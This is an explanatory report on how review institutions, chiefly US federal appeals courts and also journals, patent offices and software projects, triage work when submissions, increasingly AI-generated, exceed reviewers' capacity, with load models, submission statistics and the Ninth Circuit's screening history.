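# Triage and the quality of review when AI output exceeds reviewers' capacity

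## What review is for and what triage changes

In an institution that checks other people's work, triage means deciding how much checking each submission will get, before anyone judges whether it is sound. Hospitals sort patients similarly when casualties outnumber doctors. Institutions start to triage when submissions arrive faster than their reviewers can read them, and AI systems that write text and code at almost no cost are pushing many institutions towards that point. These include scientific journals, courts, patent offices and software projects, as well as organisations that ask a person to approve the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or changing files on a user's behalf.

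The United States federal courts of appeals reached that point in the 1960s and have practised triage ever since. Court rules, official statistics, judges' own accounts and outside research provide a long record of it.

### How an ordinary appeal works

A federal dispute starts in a trial court or, for some subjects, before a government agency. The losing party can normally appeal to a court of appeals, most of which cover a region called a circuit. That party, the appellant, must persuade the judges that the trial court or agency made an error. U.S. Courts' *Appeals* explains that the opponent tries to show that the decision was correct, or that any error was too small to affect the outcome. Both sides argue in written briefs, and the judges work from the record of the earlier proceedings, without hearing witnesses or taking new evidence.

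Three judges sit on each appeal. In the traditional procedure, they read the briefs and then hear oral argument, in which each side gets about fifteen minutes and spends much of it answering questions. According to the Judicial Learning Center's *The Appeal Process*, the judges then meet and vote, and one of them writes the court's opinion, which can take weeks or months. A judge who disagrees may write a dissent. The court can let the decision below stand (affirm), overturn it (reverse), or send the case back for more work (remand). *Judicial Triage* (Vladeck and Gulati, 2005) reports that in most circuits the draft opinion goes to all the court's judges before publication, so that they can catch conflicts with earlier rulings. Once published, the opinion binds later cases in the circuit.

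A party who loses in the court of appeals can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, but it almost never does, so the court of appeals is nearly always the last to review it. The Supreme Court heard argument in 86 cases in its 2010 term, while the courts of appeals were receiving more than 55,000 a year.

In *Judicial Attention as a Scarce Resource*, Levy (2013) identifies two functions of appellate review, correcting errors and developing the law. Developing the law includes keeping it consistent, so that different judges give the same answer to people with the same problem. Review also teaches the people whose work is reviewed. A trial judge who reads why a ruling was reversed will rule differently next time, which helps litigants who never appeal. Researchers whose papers are rejected and junior programmers whose changes come back with comments learn in the same way. Consistency and teaching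 both depend on reviewers giving reasons. A court that wrote only "affirmed" or "reversed" might correct every error before it without settling any question for anyone else.

### Two kinds of error and the default outcome

Courts, journals and software projects use different words for the same things, so this report uses one set of terms. An *item* is one thing submitted for review, such as an appeal, a paper, a code change or an action that an AI agent proposes. Triage sends some items to a *full track*, where they get the institution's ordinary, complete review, and others to a *fast track*, with less reviewer time, fewer reviewers or no written reasons.

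On either track, review can fail by letting a fault stand, which is a *missed error*, or by rejecting or delaying a sound item, which is a *wrongful stop*. An appeal reviews an earlier decision, so a missed error is a wrong decision affirmed, and a wrongful stop is a right decision reversed or left unsettled until the appeal is heard.

Which of these errors a hurried reviewer makes depends largely on the *default outcome*, which is what happens to an item if the reviewer finds nothing or does nothing. In an appeals court, the lower court's decision stands by default. The appellant has to show an error, so a panel that reads too fast to see one affirms the decision. Similarly, if the Supreme Court's justices split evenly, the lower court's decision stands. Hurry in such a court should therefore lead to missed errors.

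The default outcome differs between publishing and software. A magazine editor with hundreds of manuscripts and a dozen slots prints nothing unread, so an editor who rushes mostly errs by turning down good writers. A programmer checking a colleague's code can finish by clicking "approve", while objecting means writing an explanation and reading a second version, so a programmer who rushes tends to approve the code and let faults through. But if the programmer never opens the request, the change waits. The designer of a review process therefore has to decide what happens when a reviewer finds no faults and what happens when nobody reviews the work.

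The default also makes an institution's statistics hard to interpret. Courts affirm in most of the appeals they decide without argument and in short opinions that set no precedent. Vladeck and Gulati offer three possible explanations. Screening may work, so that the decision below was plainly right in the cases on the fast track. The staff who prepare these cases may be so busy that they notice only glaring errors. Or courts may lean towards affirming because anything else makes more work. A high affirmance rate is consistent with all three, and in 2005 nobody had systematically tried to tell them apart. *Lightened Scrutiny*, by Huang, later reported evidence suggesting that judges' workload affects how appeals come out.

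### The "crisis of volume"

In 1950 the courts of appeals received 73 appeals for each judgeship. Judges could hear argument and publish a full opinion in nearly every case. Lawyers still call this the Learned Hand model, after a famous judge of the period.

It did not survive the next three decades. Levy (2014), in *Judging Justice on Appeal*, a review of William Richman and William Reynolds's book *Injustice on Appeal*, reports that the regional courts had 3,899 appeals in 1960, 11,662 in 1970, 23,200 in 1980 and 55,992 in 2010. Appeals rose more than fourteenfold, while the number of judgeships went from 68 to 167. The population had grown, Congress had passed a great deal of new federal law, and the courts had found new rights in the Constitution. In 1964 the legal scholar Charles Wright estimated that a judge could handle about 60 cases a year, and other estimates at the time ran to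 80 or 100. The courts were receiving 137 per judgeship by 1978 and nearly 370 by 2008.

The phrase "crisis of volume" comes from the title of a 1974 book by Daniel Meador. *Managing Appeals in Federal Courts* (Tonry and Katzmann, 1988) set out three choices. Congress could create more judgeships, Congress could send fewer cases to the appeals courts, or the courts could decide cases faster. More judges would cost money, and some feared they might lower the quality of the bench and make the law less settled. Sending fewer cases would close off some people's route to a federal court. Neither idea got far in Congress. As of 2013, it had created no appellate judgeships since 1990, and over the same period it had added criminal and immigration cases to the courts' load.

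The remaining option was to decide appeals faster, which the courts had already begun to do. In 1964 the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, decided that judges should publish only opinions of general value as precedent. The Fifth Circuit began cutting back oral argument in 1968. From 1973 the courts received money for central staffs of lawyers to screen cases and draft decisions. A 1979 rule change confirmed that three judges could skip argument if they found an appeal frivolous, the main issue already settled, or argument unlikely to help. *Case Management Procedures in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (McKenna, Hooper and Clark, 2000) describes special panels that existed by the late 1990s to decide unargued cases. In 2011 the courts heard no argument in about three quarters of the appeals they decided on the merits, and they issued unpublished decisions in 85%.

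These ways of saving effort usually occur together, which may be the most important fact about the system. Levy found that a case decided without oral argument usually also gets a draft from staff instead of from a judge's own office, and almost always ends in an unpublished decision. One sorting decision, made early and on little information, determines most of what happens afterwards.

Vladeck and Gulati describe the result as two separate courts within one. On what they call the Learned Hand track, three judges read the briefs, study the record, hear oral argument, deliberate and sign a reasoned opinion. They call the other track the "black box". Someone selects the case early, sometimes before the parties have filed briefs, staff do most of the work, and the court issues a short unsigned decision. Their impression, based on experience and judges' published statements, was that judges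 on this track generally do not read the briefs, review the record or research the law themselves. They acknowledged that few statistics existed to check this.

### The case for triage and the case against it

The case for triage begins with caseloads that leave no court enough time to give every case the Learned Hand treatment. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit decided 492 cases per active judge. Vladeck and Gulati assume 2,000 working hours a year and get about four hours per case, in which the judge must read the briefs and record, hear argument, confer and write. That leaves no time for the nearly 1,000 other cases in which the same judge sits while a colleague writes. In the Eleventh Circuit, with 843 cases per judge, the figure falls below two and a half hours.

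Cases also differ in how much treatment they need. Suppose a judge has 400 hours for 100 appeals. Equal shares give each appeal four hours. If eighty of them are simple enough to decide properly in two, the judge can spend twelve hours on each of the other twenty without making anyone worse off. Levy defends the courts in roughly this way, arguing that the fair test is whether judges could do better with the time they have, since they can't get more. Levy tentatively concludes that existing practice is fairly consistent with trying to get the most error correction and legal development out of limited attention. Sentencing and immigration appeals, for instance, often raise narrow questions that a court can settle without argument or a long opinion. Tonry and Katzmann report a related point from John Godbold, an appellate judge who directed the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research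 agency. He said that courts spend their days drawing distinctions between cases and can reasonably draw them in their procedures too.

All of this assumes that someone can tell, without much effort, which eighty appeals are the simple ones. Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit, who defended giving big cases more time, admitted that he had found no way to sort cases except by looking closely at each one. If he is right, triage must either use much of the attention it was meant to save or rely on guesswork. Levy accepts that the courts' practice rests on claims about which cases need less attention, and that researchers can and should test those claims.

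Critics object first that the people on the fast track are mostly *pro se* litigants (those without a lawyer), prisoners, immigrants and social security claimants. Pro se appeals alone made up nearly half of all filings in 2011. Richman and Reynolds contrast the litigant in an important antitrust case, who gets the full procedure, with a poor, unrepresented one who has a dull, familiar problem. A review essay in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, criticizes courts for lavishing attention on cases with superficial marks of importance. A dull case can still contain a serious mistake. In *Statistical Precedent*, Copus adds that circuit judges are the main source of error correction in the federal courts, and expects them to make more errors themselves as their time runs short.

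The other objection is that nobody outside the court can see any of this happening. As early as 1978, the Federal Judicial Center's *Central Legal Staffs in the United States Courts of Appeals* recorded the worry that overburdened judges would accept staff recommendations without much judgment of their own. A loser who gets two unsigned paragraphs cannot tell whether a judge thought hard about the case. The court itself may not notice when its decisions are inconsistent. In *United States v. Rivera-Sanchez*, decided in 2000, Ninth Circuit judges discovered that their court had issued at least twenty unpublished decisions that took different approaches to whether certain defendants should get a new sentencing or only a corrected record. Vladeck and Gulati remark that the eventual answer was little comfort to those whose sentences had depended on it. It is harder to say how common such inconsistencies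 are. In a poll of 122 circuit judges, 27% said the unpublished opinions lawyers cited to them were occasionally inconsistent with published ones, or hard to reconcile with them, and 3% said this happened often or very often.

Richman and Reynolds go further and liken the appeals courts to the Supreme Court, which picks the cases it will hear. Congress gave the Supreme Court that power, whereas the appeals courts took something like it for themselves. Levy thinks the comparison is overdone because judges still decide the fast-track cases. That is true, but how much it weakens the comparison depends on what the judges do before they sign.

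### What cheap generation changes

The flood of appeals came from more people, more law and more rights, but somebody still had to write each appeal, which limited the volume. In Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that many institutions relied on such a limit, usually without having planned it, and that generative AI has removed it. A magazine could accept submissions from anyone because a story took weeks to write and an editor could reject it in minutes. Once a story takes a minute to produce, even a tiny chance of acceptance makes it worth sending, but the editor still needs as long to reject it. Readers could also stop early when the prose was clumsy or careless, whereas fluent prose is now little evidence of care.

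Schneier and Sanders list scientific papers, open-source software and court filings, particularly from people who represent themselves, among the things now arriving in bulk. Appeals courts already send those litigants' cases down the fast track. AI also makes patent applications easier to produce, and agents can propose actions faster than a person can read them.

One response is to stop accepting items. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* did so in 2023, when AI-generated stories swamped its editors, and while submissions were closed every good story was wrongly stopped. It later reopened, saying it could adequately separate human work from machine work, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that anyone can keep doing so for long. They also note that wealthier people have always been able to pay for help with their writing, and that AI now gives similar help to scientists working in a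 second language and to citizens writing to their representatives. Some of the extra volume is therefore sound work that the difficulty of writing used to keep out, and an institution that treats all the extra volume as junk will reject that work too.

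## Measuring the load against the capacity to review

An institution that waits for its error figures to worsen will notice an overload late, because it mostly counts the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 items a month, one item in ten contains an error, and they find 80% of the errors. They catch 80 and miss 20. Two years later they receive 1,690 items, have less time for each and find only half of the errors. They now catch about 85 and miss about 85, so the number caught has risen only slightly even though the number missed has quadrupled.

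Comparing the hours that review needs with the hours that reviewers have gives an earlier warning. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the comparison as a condition. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, L the time a reviewer needs for one item at the depth the institution requires, and C the reviewer time available in that period for work at that depth. Reviewers can give every item its proper review only if

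V × L ≤ C

The load is V × L, and the coverage ratio is capacity divided by load, C/(V × L). When the ratio falls below one, reviewers must either leave some items unread or read items less carefully, and either way they find a smaller share of the faults. As evidence that reviewers do become less careful when short of time, Naito cites research on patent examiners, who search less and grant more when they get fewer hours per application.

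L has to be the time an item needs, which may differ from the time reviewers spend on it. If an institution uses the time spent, the ratio will be near one however overloaded the reviewers are, because they use up their hours and then stop. Timing a sample of items that reviewers handle without hurry gives a better estimate. Naito also suggests plotting daily workload against errors discovered later, such as wrong approvals and reversals, and setting the limit below the point where errors begin to rise.

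Charles Wright's estimate that an appeals judge can handle 60 cases a year is a suitable measure of review capacity. Dividing it by the number of appeals per judgeship gives a coverage ratio of 0.44 in 1978, when there were 137, and 0.16 in 2008, when there were about 370. The most generous estimate of the time, 100 cases a year, gives ratios of 0.73 and 0.27. These ratios are rough because many appeals end before any judge decides them and the estimates assumed full treatment for every case. But even if half of the 2008 appeals had ended early, the ratio would have stayed well below one.

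### Why compound growth overtakes steady hiring

Naito assumes that load grows by a fixed percentage each year and that capacity grows by a fixed amount, as it does when an institution hires the same number of reviewers every year. If g is the yearly growth rate of the load, a is the yearly addition to capacity as a fraction of its starting level, and s is the coverage ratio at the start, load catches up with capacity after t years, where

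(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

The left side multiplies by the same factor every year and the right side only adds the same amount, so the left side wins eventually, however large s and a are. Taking logarithms gives

t = [ln(s) + ln(1 + a × t)] / ln(1 + g)

Starting slack and hiring both enter the formula through logarithms, so large increases in either only modestly delay the date when load exceeds capacity. Changing the growth rate has a larger effect because the formula divides by it.

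An institution that receives 1,000 items a month, each needing 30 minutes of review, needs 500 hours of review a month. If its reviewers have 600 hours available, its coverage ratio (hours available divided by hours needed) is 1.2. If the load grows 30% a year and the institution adds no reviewers, the load will reach capacity in ln(1.2)/ln(1.3) years, or about eight months.

| After | Items a month | Hours needed | Coverage ratio | Minutes available per item |
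|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 500 | 1.20 | 36 |
| 1 year | 1,300 | 650 | 0.92 | 28 |
| 2 years | 1,690 | 845 | 0.71 | 21 |
| 3 years | 2,197 | 1,099 | 0.55 | 16 |

With 60 hours of monthly capacity added every year, load overtakes capacity after about thirteen months instead of eight. If load grows 30% a year, doubling the staff at the start delays this by ln(2)/ln(1.3) years, or about 2.6, to 3.3 years. At 15% growth, load overtakes the doubled capacity after 6.3 years. Doubling the staff again at 30% growth adds another 2.6 years but requires 1,200 extra hours a month instead of 600. Naito therefore proposes to limit what enters review.

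If capacity also grows by a percentage each year, overload comes only if the load grows faster. In the appeals courts, the caseload grew by an average of about 5.5% a year between 1960 and 2010, or about fourteenfold in total, while judgeships grew by 1.8% a year. The courts had decades to change their procedures, but a load growing by 30% a year would rise fourteenfold in ten years.

Naito calls the condition a hypothesis and has not fitted it to any institution's records. It is meant for places where anyone may submit, a person or organisation answers for errors, errors can do serious harm, and no mechanical check can settle whether an item is right. It does not cover a hospital whose own staff review AI-assisted diagnoses, because the hospital's caseload limits the volume, or work that a computer can check outright, such as a formal proof. The claim that capacity grows slowly also depends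 on people doing the reviewing. If AI tools did a growing share of it to the required standard, capacity could compound too.

A constant growth rate is probably the least realistic assumption. Growth can stop, but overload can also speed it up. Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, model a scientific community in which review scores become less reliable once submissions exceed reviewers' capacity. Unreliable scores give weak papers a better chance of acceptance, so more authors find it worth submitting them, which overloads reviewers further. When Liu and Tan lowered the model's submission-cost parameter by 60%, with small changes to capacity and reliability, the share of authors who submit rose from 53% to nearly 100%. The average quality of accepted papers fell from 0.45 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose these parameters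 instead of estimating them, so the model shows that such a spiral is possible but can't be used to estimate how close a real conference is to one.

### How fast submissions are growing

Some institutions report growth rates close to 30%. Liu and Tan take conference figures from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles them. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 27% a year. Submissions to ICML rose from 1,676 to 12,107, and those to ICLR from 490 to 11,672. Well over half of that period came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so much of the growth must come from the field itself. Larger fields also have more potential reviewers, so submission counts alone don't show how much the gap between submissions and reviewers has widened.

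Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, had access to the full editorial records of *Organization Science*, a management journal. They found that it received 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. They treat the earlier period as pre-ChatGPT, although about half of it came after ChatGPT's release. If submissions had already started to rise in those months, the comparison understates the change.

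Gartenberg and colleagues measured how much of the new material contained AI writing by scoring the abstracts with Pangram, a commercial classifier that rates text from 0% (human) to 100% (AI-generated). To check for false alarms, they scored abstracts from the two years before ChatGPT, and Pangram rated nearly all of them as human. They also scored about 230 full manuscripts, because an author might use AI for the abstract alone. Papers with high-scoring abstracts usually scored high throughout, though individual papers varied a good deal. An outside evaluation had found that Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand. Even so, they report only totals and draw no conclusions about single papers.

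By February 2026 most submissions showed some AI writing. The number with little or none had fallen, so AI-assisted manuscripts account for all of the net increase. Editors rejected 44% of manuscripts scoring under 15% for AI writing without sending them to reviewers (a "desk rejection"), compared with 70% of those scoring above 70%. They invited revisions of about 12% of the first group and 3% of the second. Part of this difference may reflect who relies heavily on AI rather than AI making papers worse, because the link between AI writing and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author. Submissions using AI also rose more at business schools whose publishing had shifted towards a prominent list of journals after the list appeared in 2005, which suggests that pressure to publish contributed to the rise.

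The journal kept up by finding more volunteers. It went from six to eleven deputy editors and from about 30 to 60 active senior editors, and the load on each editor and reviewer stayed level or fell. A rise of 42% over two years is about 19% a year, and growth at that rate would use up a doubling of capacity in roughly four years. Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired" and regard the present system as unsustainable.

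Many other journals are growing at least as fast. In *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), Dahl, the general manager of ScholarOne, a manuscript system used by many journals, reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier, compared with a 17% increase the year before. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, which often have part-time editors and little administrative help.

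Almost all of the 2025 growth in applications to Japan's patent office came in December. The JPO's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) shows 30,507 patent applications in November and 82,188 in December. The total for the year was 358,313, up 16.8%. Had December matched November, the total would have been about 306,600, almost exactly the figure for 2024. Applications from abroad rose by only 1.5% over the year, according to the EU-Japan Centre, so the surge was overwhelmingly domestic. Naito notes that the trade press linked it to AI-assisted drafting, but the counts don't show how the applications were written. A single month is also too little data to establish a growth rate. And because Japanese examiners start work only when someone requests examination, up to three years after filing, the extra work may reach them late, and some of it may never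 reach them.

### AI use in lawsuits and the number of lawsuits

AI output is hardest to measure in courts because AI detectors work poorly on legal writing, which has a narrow vocabulary and standard passages. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) describes a study of complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits, in four state courts. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings.

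The researchers therefore needed legal documents that they knew involved AI, which they took from a public database of filings in which judges had caught made-up citations. They used nearly 1,000 of these, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). They combined them with control documents and estimated what share of new complaints resembled the known AI filings more closely than filings from before ChatGPT. By this method, AI-assisted drafting rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and says the figures exclude debt collection cases. Focal News reports that the share among people without lawyers in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in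 2026, and that it was about a third for complaints filed by lawyers.

These shares of filed complaints can't show how many of the people who filed them would have sued anyway, using a form from the library or a letter in their own words. Stanford HAI acknowledges this limit in the full title of its account, which continues "but Proving It Is Another Matter". Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, told Focal News that many people without lawyers now use AI in place of internet searches or library visits. To the extent that they do, AI changes what complaints look like without increasing their number.

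Civil cases in state courts also rose, from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Contract disputes drove the increase, while injury and property cases did not rise. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts, which compiles the figures, said that administrators do not know for certain whether AI is responsible.

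The federal evidence is more suggestive. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases that excludes prisoners' suits, found that the share filed pro se rose to 16.8% in fiscal 2025 after staying around 11% for years. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text. Both the timing and the concentration among people who previously had the least help are consistent with an effect of AI. But Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls AI detectors "a limited signal" because they are prone to flag people writing in a second language, and because paraphrasing cut one detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

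For someone planning a court's staffing, the cause of the rise in complaints matters less than the hours needed to review them, because a judge has to read each one whether a person or an AI wrote it. The cause becomes important when the planner has to guess whether the rise will continue.

### Why a count of items can mislead

All of these figures count items, but the load is the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. If volume rises 15% a year and each item takes 13% longer, the load rises by 30%, and an institution that tracks only its intake sees half of that increase.

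Patent applications vary widely in size. Naito compares an application that has three claims (the numbered statements of what the inventor wants to protect) and a ten-page description with one that has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references, though each counts as one application. Some patent offices already allow for this by charging for size. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth, and a study of more than 200,000 of its applications found that those with more claims took longer to examine. Such counts are a reasonable stand-in for effort until applicants have a reason to change them. After the office introduced its fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, so anyone estimating the load from the number of claims would have thought the work was getting lighter.

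Counting court cases also misses differences in workload, since a case counts once whether the parties file two motions or thirty. *Pro Se Automation* supplements its case counts with 46 million entries from court dockets, the running lists of everything filed in a case, to measure activity within cases. When AI makes a motion as easy to draft as a complaint, the work per case can grow even if nobody files a new case.

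AI writing could raise or lower the review time per item. At *Organization Science*, abstracts have become markedly harder to read since 2022, with longer words and more jargon, which should slow editors down. But heavily AI-written papers are the most likely to be rejected at the first screen, where they take up no reviewer time, so total hours may have risen by less than the 42% rise in submissions. Naito expects reviewers to need more time when they can't tell where a statement came from, because they must first work out whether it is a measurement, an inference or a guess. Nobody has measured the size of that effect.

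Capacity is just as easy to miscount. More than 30% of the reviews that *Organization Science* receives now contain some AI writing. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, and allowed for differences between reviewers, the AI-written ones emphasized theory more and data less. A journal that counts every completed review in full will overstate its capacity if some reviews skip the data.

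### Warning signs

An institution that cannot estimate L well enough to calculate the coverage ratio can still watch for the effects of overload. The easiest to see is the backlog, which grows each month by the hours of work that arrive and shrinks by the hours reviewers work. Dividing the backlog by a month's reviewing hours gives the approximate wait in months. In the worked example, the backlog does not look serious until load has exceeded capacity for more than a year. Reviewers who insist on 30 minutes per item have no backlog for eight months and are only about 90 hours behind, less than a week's work, at the end of the first year. At the end of the second year, they are about 1,800 hours behind, and a new item waits three months.

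Reviewers can also keep the backlog at zero by hurrying. After two years, the same staff could clear all 1,690 items every month by spending 21 minutes on each, and a manager who looked only at waiting times would not notice a problem. This is why minutes per item should be reported with the backlog. Minutes per item may fall for harmless reasons, such as better software or simpler items, so it is more useful to compare items of similar length and type reviewed at different dates.

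The share of items that reviewers decide without comment is another sign of overload, because writing reasons takes time and a hurried reviewer can leave them out. A rising share points to missed errors in software, where the default is to approve, and to sound papers turned away at journals, where the default is to reject. Dahl reports that desk rejections on ScholarOne grew 72% between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions grew 43%. The number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49.

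Those numbers could mean that editors are short of time, or that more of what they receive deserves a quick rejection. Dahl uses them as a rough measure of quality and concedes that the platform's data cannot explain the surge. A journal could help answer this by comparing how often editors rejected papers of the same standard without review before and after the surge. If the rate rose, editors have become more likely to reject such papers, and a change in submissions cannot be the only explanation.

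## Sorting items into a full track and a fast track

Once the load exceeds capacity, some items will get less than a full review, and the institution must either choose which ones or leave it to chance. In June 1970 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, chose to screen its cases. Its appeals had risen from 877 in 1966 to an estimated 1,600 in 1970, and about 500 cases were ready for argument but had no hearing date. *In Re Amendment of Rule 3* (1970) sets out the screening procedure, which the court adopted with two judges dissenting.

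### Who reads first and who can object

The judges lent three of their law clerks at a time to read the briefs in every case that was ready for argument. When a clerk thought argument would not help the court, the clerk also read the record, wrote a memorandum on the main issues and passed everything to three judges. The case went onto the fast track only if all three agreed, and otherwise returned to the argument calendar. After a unanimous vote, either side's lawyer could still get fifteen minutes of argument by asking within ten days.

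The judges wrote that a party's poverty or lack of a lawyer would be "wholly immaterial" to this decision. When such a party could not attend, the court skipped oral argument because it thought hearing only the other side would be unfair. But unless the questions were also simple, the case stayed with a regular panel, and a clerk researched the issues for the judges.

The court dropped screening in 1975, when it began to allow shorter arguments, and brought it back in 1982. Cecil studied the new program's first two years for the Federal Judicial Center in *Administration of Justice in a Large Appellate Court* (1985). Staff attorneys now did the first reading. Any one judge could still send a case back, and several judges told Cecil that they supported the program only because of that right.

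The lawyers, however, had lost theirs. They could explain why they wanted oral argument, and at least one lawyer did so in 22% of the cases, but it made almost no difference. Judges sent back 20% of those cases and 17% of the others. The staff handbook also now listed pro se status among the grounds for the fast track, though it told staff to watch for such appeals that raised complex or novel issues.

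The 1979 rule on skipping oral argument requires a unanimous panel in every circuit, but circuits differ in who sorts the cases first. *Deciding Cases Without Argument* (Cecil and Stienstra, 1987) compared four circuits. Third Circuit judges sorted cases themselves, while the other three circuits relied on staff. The four had nearly identical written criteria, and their judges described much the same kind of case as suitable for the fast track, with simple issues, a clear outcome and strong precedent. Yet the share of cases they decided without argument varied considerably. Cecil and Stienstra attributed the difference to judges' views of what argument was for. Judges who saw it only as a source of information were more willing to skip it than those who also wanted to show the parties that someone had listened.

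### How staff scored difficulty

In the Ninth Circuit, a staff attorney spent 30 to 60 minutes on each new case. After checking that the court had the power to hear it, the attorney coded up to ten legal issues and gave the case a weight of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10, based on how much of the judges' time it would need. Civil and agency cases started at 5, and criminal and habeas corpus cases (in which prisoners challenge their detention) started at 3. The attorney then adjusted the weight up or down, giving more weight to cases likely to set a precedent.

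A case could go on the fast track if its result was clear, or if the result was close but the legal standard was settled and the decision was unlikely to guide later cases. In the handbook's example, whether police had good enough grounds to search a closet was a fast-track question even if the answer was uncertain, but whether they had grounds to search a particular computer memory file was not, because the answer might become a precedent. Staff also applied a "bus trip test", which a case passed if a judge could carry the papers on a bus commute and decide on the way both that the case needed no argument and who should win.

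These criteria measure how hard a case is and how much it matters to the law, not how likely the decision below was to be wrong. Screening by difficulty will find faulty items only to the extent that the hard items are also the faulty ones.

The fast track saved judges' time but took a lot of staff time. For each case, a staff attorney wrote a memorandum on the facts and the law, which brought the total to three or four days' work. Each attorney could manage four cases a month, so fourteen attorneys could prepare 56. The court had hoped for 60 a month and averaged about 40. Cecil and Stienstra found that the number fell whenever the court moved staff to other work, such as a backlog of motions. When it moved them back, 60 cases a month reached the judges, but the motions piled up again. The Fifth Circuit sent cases to its judges without memoranda when its staff were overloaded. The Ninth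 Circuit's judges refused to do this, so their fast track could grow only as fast as the staff did.

### What the judges sent back

In two years the screening panels sent back 170 of their 956 cases (18%). The weights predicted these returns well. Judges sent back only four of about 600 cases with a weight of 1, but they sent back 44% of those with a weight of 3 and all of the heavier ones. When staff briefly interpreted the criteria more loosely to reach 60 cases a month, returns rose from 16% to 22%. To find the opposite mistake, staff also asked judges on the argument panels whether any of their cases belonged on the fast track. The judges named 18 out of 557.

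Staff and judges mostly agreed about which cases were simple, but the judges agreed less with one another. The court assigned cases to panels at random, yet one panel sent back 3% and another 34%, so an appellant's chance of being heard depended partly on which panel got the case. A return also delayed the litigant's case, because the court filled its argument calendar about eleven weeks ahead.

On most panels the three judges read a case in turn, and the first wrote a draft decision. The first judge made 81% of the returns on these panels, and the other two made about 9% each. The later judges may have been reluctant to return a case when a colleague had already drafted a decision, or the first judge may have removed the doubtful cases before they saw them. Cecil found some support for the second explanation, since panels that read in turn returned 20% of their cases, compared with 13% for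 panels whose judges all read at once and conferred by telephone.

Of the 786 cases that stayed on the fast track, the judges affirmed 82% and reversed 8%. Staff had evidently not picked only hopeless appeals, and judges could still correct mistakes on this track, but no one knows how many they overlooked. In the study's foreword, A. Leo Levin wrote that the Center had not tried to measure the quality of decisions and could not have done so.

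### The lowest tier

The fast track affected some groups much more than others. After the program began, the share of immigration cases that the Ninth Circuit decided without argument rose from 36% to 61%, while the share of private civil suits rose from 14% to 19%. People without lawyers had brought 41% of the cases that the screening panels decided. Several judges asked why a court should keep its argument time for commercial disputes and give less to cases about personal rights.

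McAlister's *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (2023) found a further division within the fast track. McAlister and research assistants coded more than 11,000 decisions that the appeals courts issued in the first half of 2017. Among appeals that the appellant lost in an unpublished decision without oral argument, decisions averaged 1,084 words when the appellant had a lawyer and 666 when the appellant did not. McAlister concludes that many circuits have three tiers, with argued cases at the top, routine cases with lawyers in the middle and pro se cases at the bottom.

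| Court of appeals | Average words, with a lawyer | Average words, pro se |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit | 621 | 178 |
| Fifth Circuit | 617 | 552 |
| Eighth Circuit | 818 | 218 |
| Tenth Circuit | 2,186 | 1,366 |
| All circuits studied | 1,084 | 666 |

Length is a rough measure of reasoning, and McAlister had to assume that the two groups of appeals were equally complex. If pro se appeals are simpler, some of the gap is harmless. But pro se decisions were 11% shorter in the Fifth Circuit and 73% shorter in the Eighth, and the appeals seem unlikely to differ that much between regions. The gap may also be wider than the table shows. About 6,400 decisions from the same months were missing from the commercial database McAlister used, and 72% of them concerned people without lawyers. In nearly 7% of the missing appeals, the appellant had won at least in part, so a later prisoner with the same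 argument would have had trouble finding out that it had worked.

In most circuits, a default rule sends a case to this tier because the appellant has no lawyer, without anyone first reading the case to see whether it is simple. The rule takes no effort to apply and is usually right, since pro se appeals succeed less often than others. But McAlister cites Copus's estimate that about 10% of civil pro se appeals are as likely to involve an error as other civil appeals. Copus would replace the default with a statistical model that predicts which decisions are likely to be wrong or to come out differently before different judges.

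Default rules also tend to outlast the overload that produced them. Federal appeals fell from 68,473 in 2005 to 44,546 in 2021, yet the share of decisions that courts left unpublished rose from 81.6% to 86.3%. The Ninth Circuit handled this better in 1983, when its backlog briefly disappeared and it moved fast-track cases onto the argument calendar. It later created a weight, 3L, for cases that would be argued whenever there was room.

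### How good a screen has to be

Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 items, 100 of which have a serious fault. They spend 30 minutes on each of 2,000 items and find 90% of the faults in those items. They spend two minutes on each of the other 8,000 and find 10% of the faults in those. This takes 76,000 minutes, or about 1,270 hours. If they divided the same time equally, they would spend 7.6 minutes on each item. Suppose they would find 35% of all the faults that way.

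| Sorting | Faulty items on the full track | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good screen | 80 | 74 | 26 |
| Chance | 20 | 26 | 74 |
| None, equal time for all | – | 35 | 65 |

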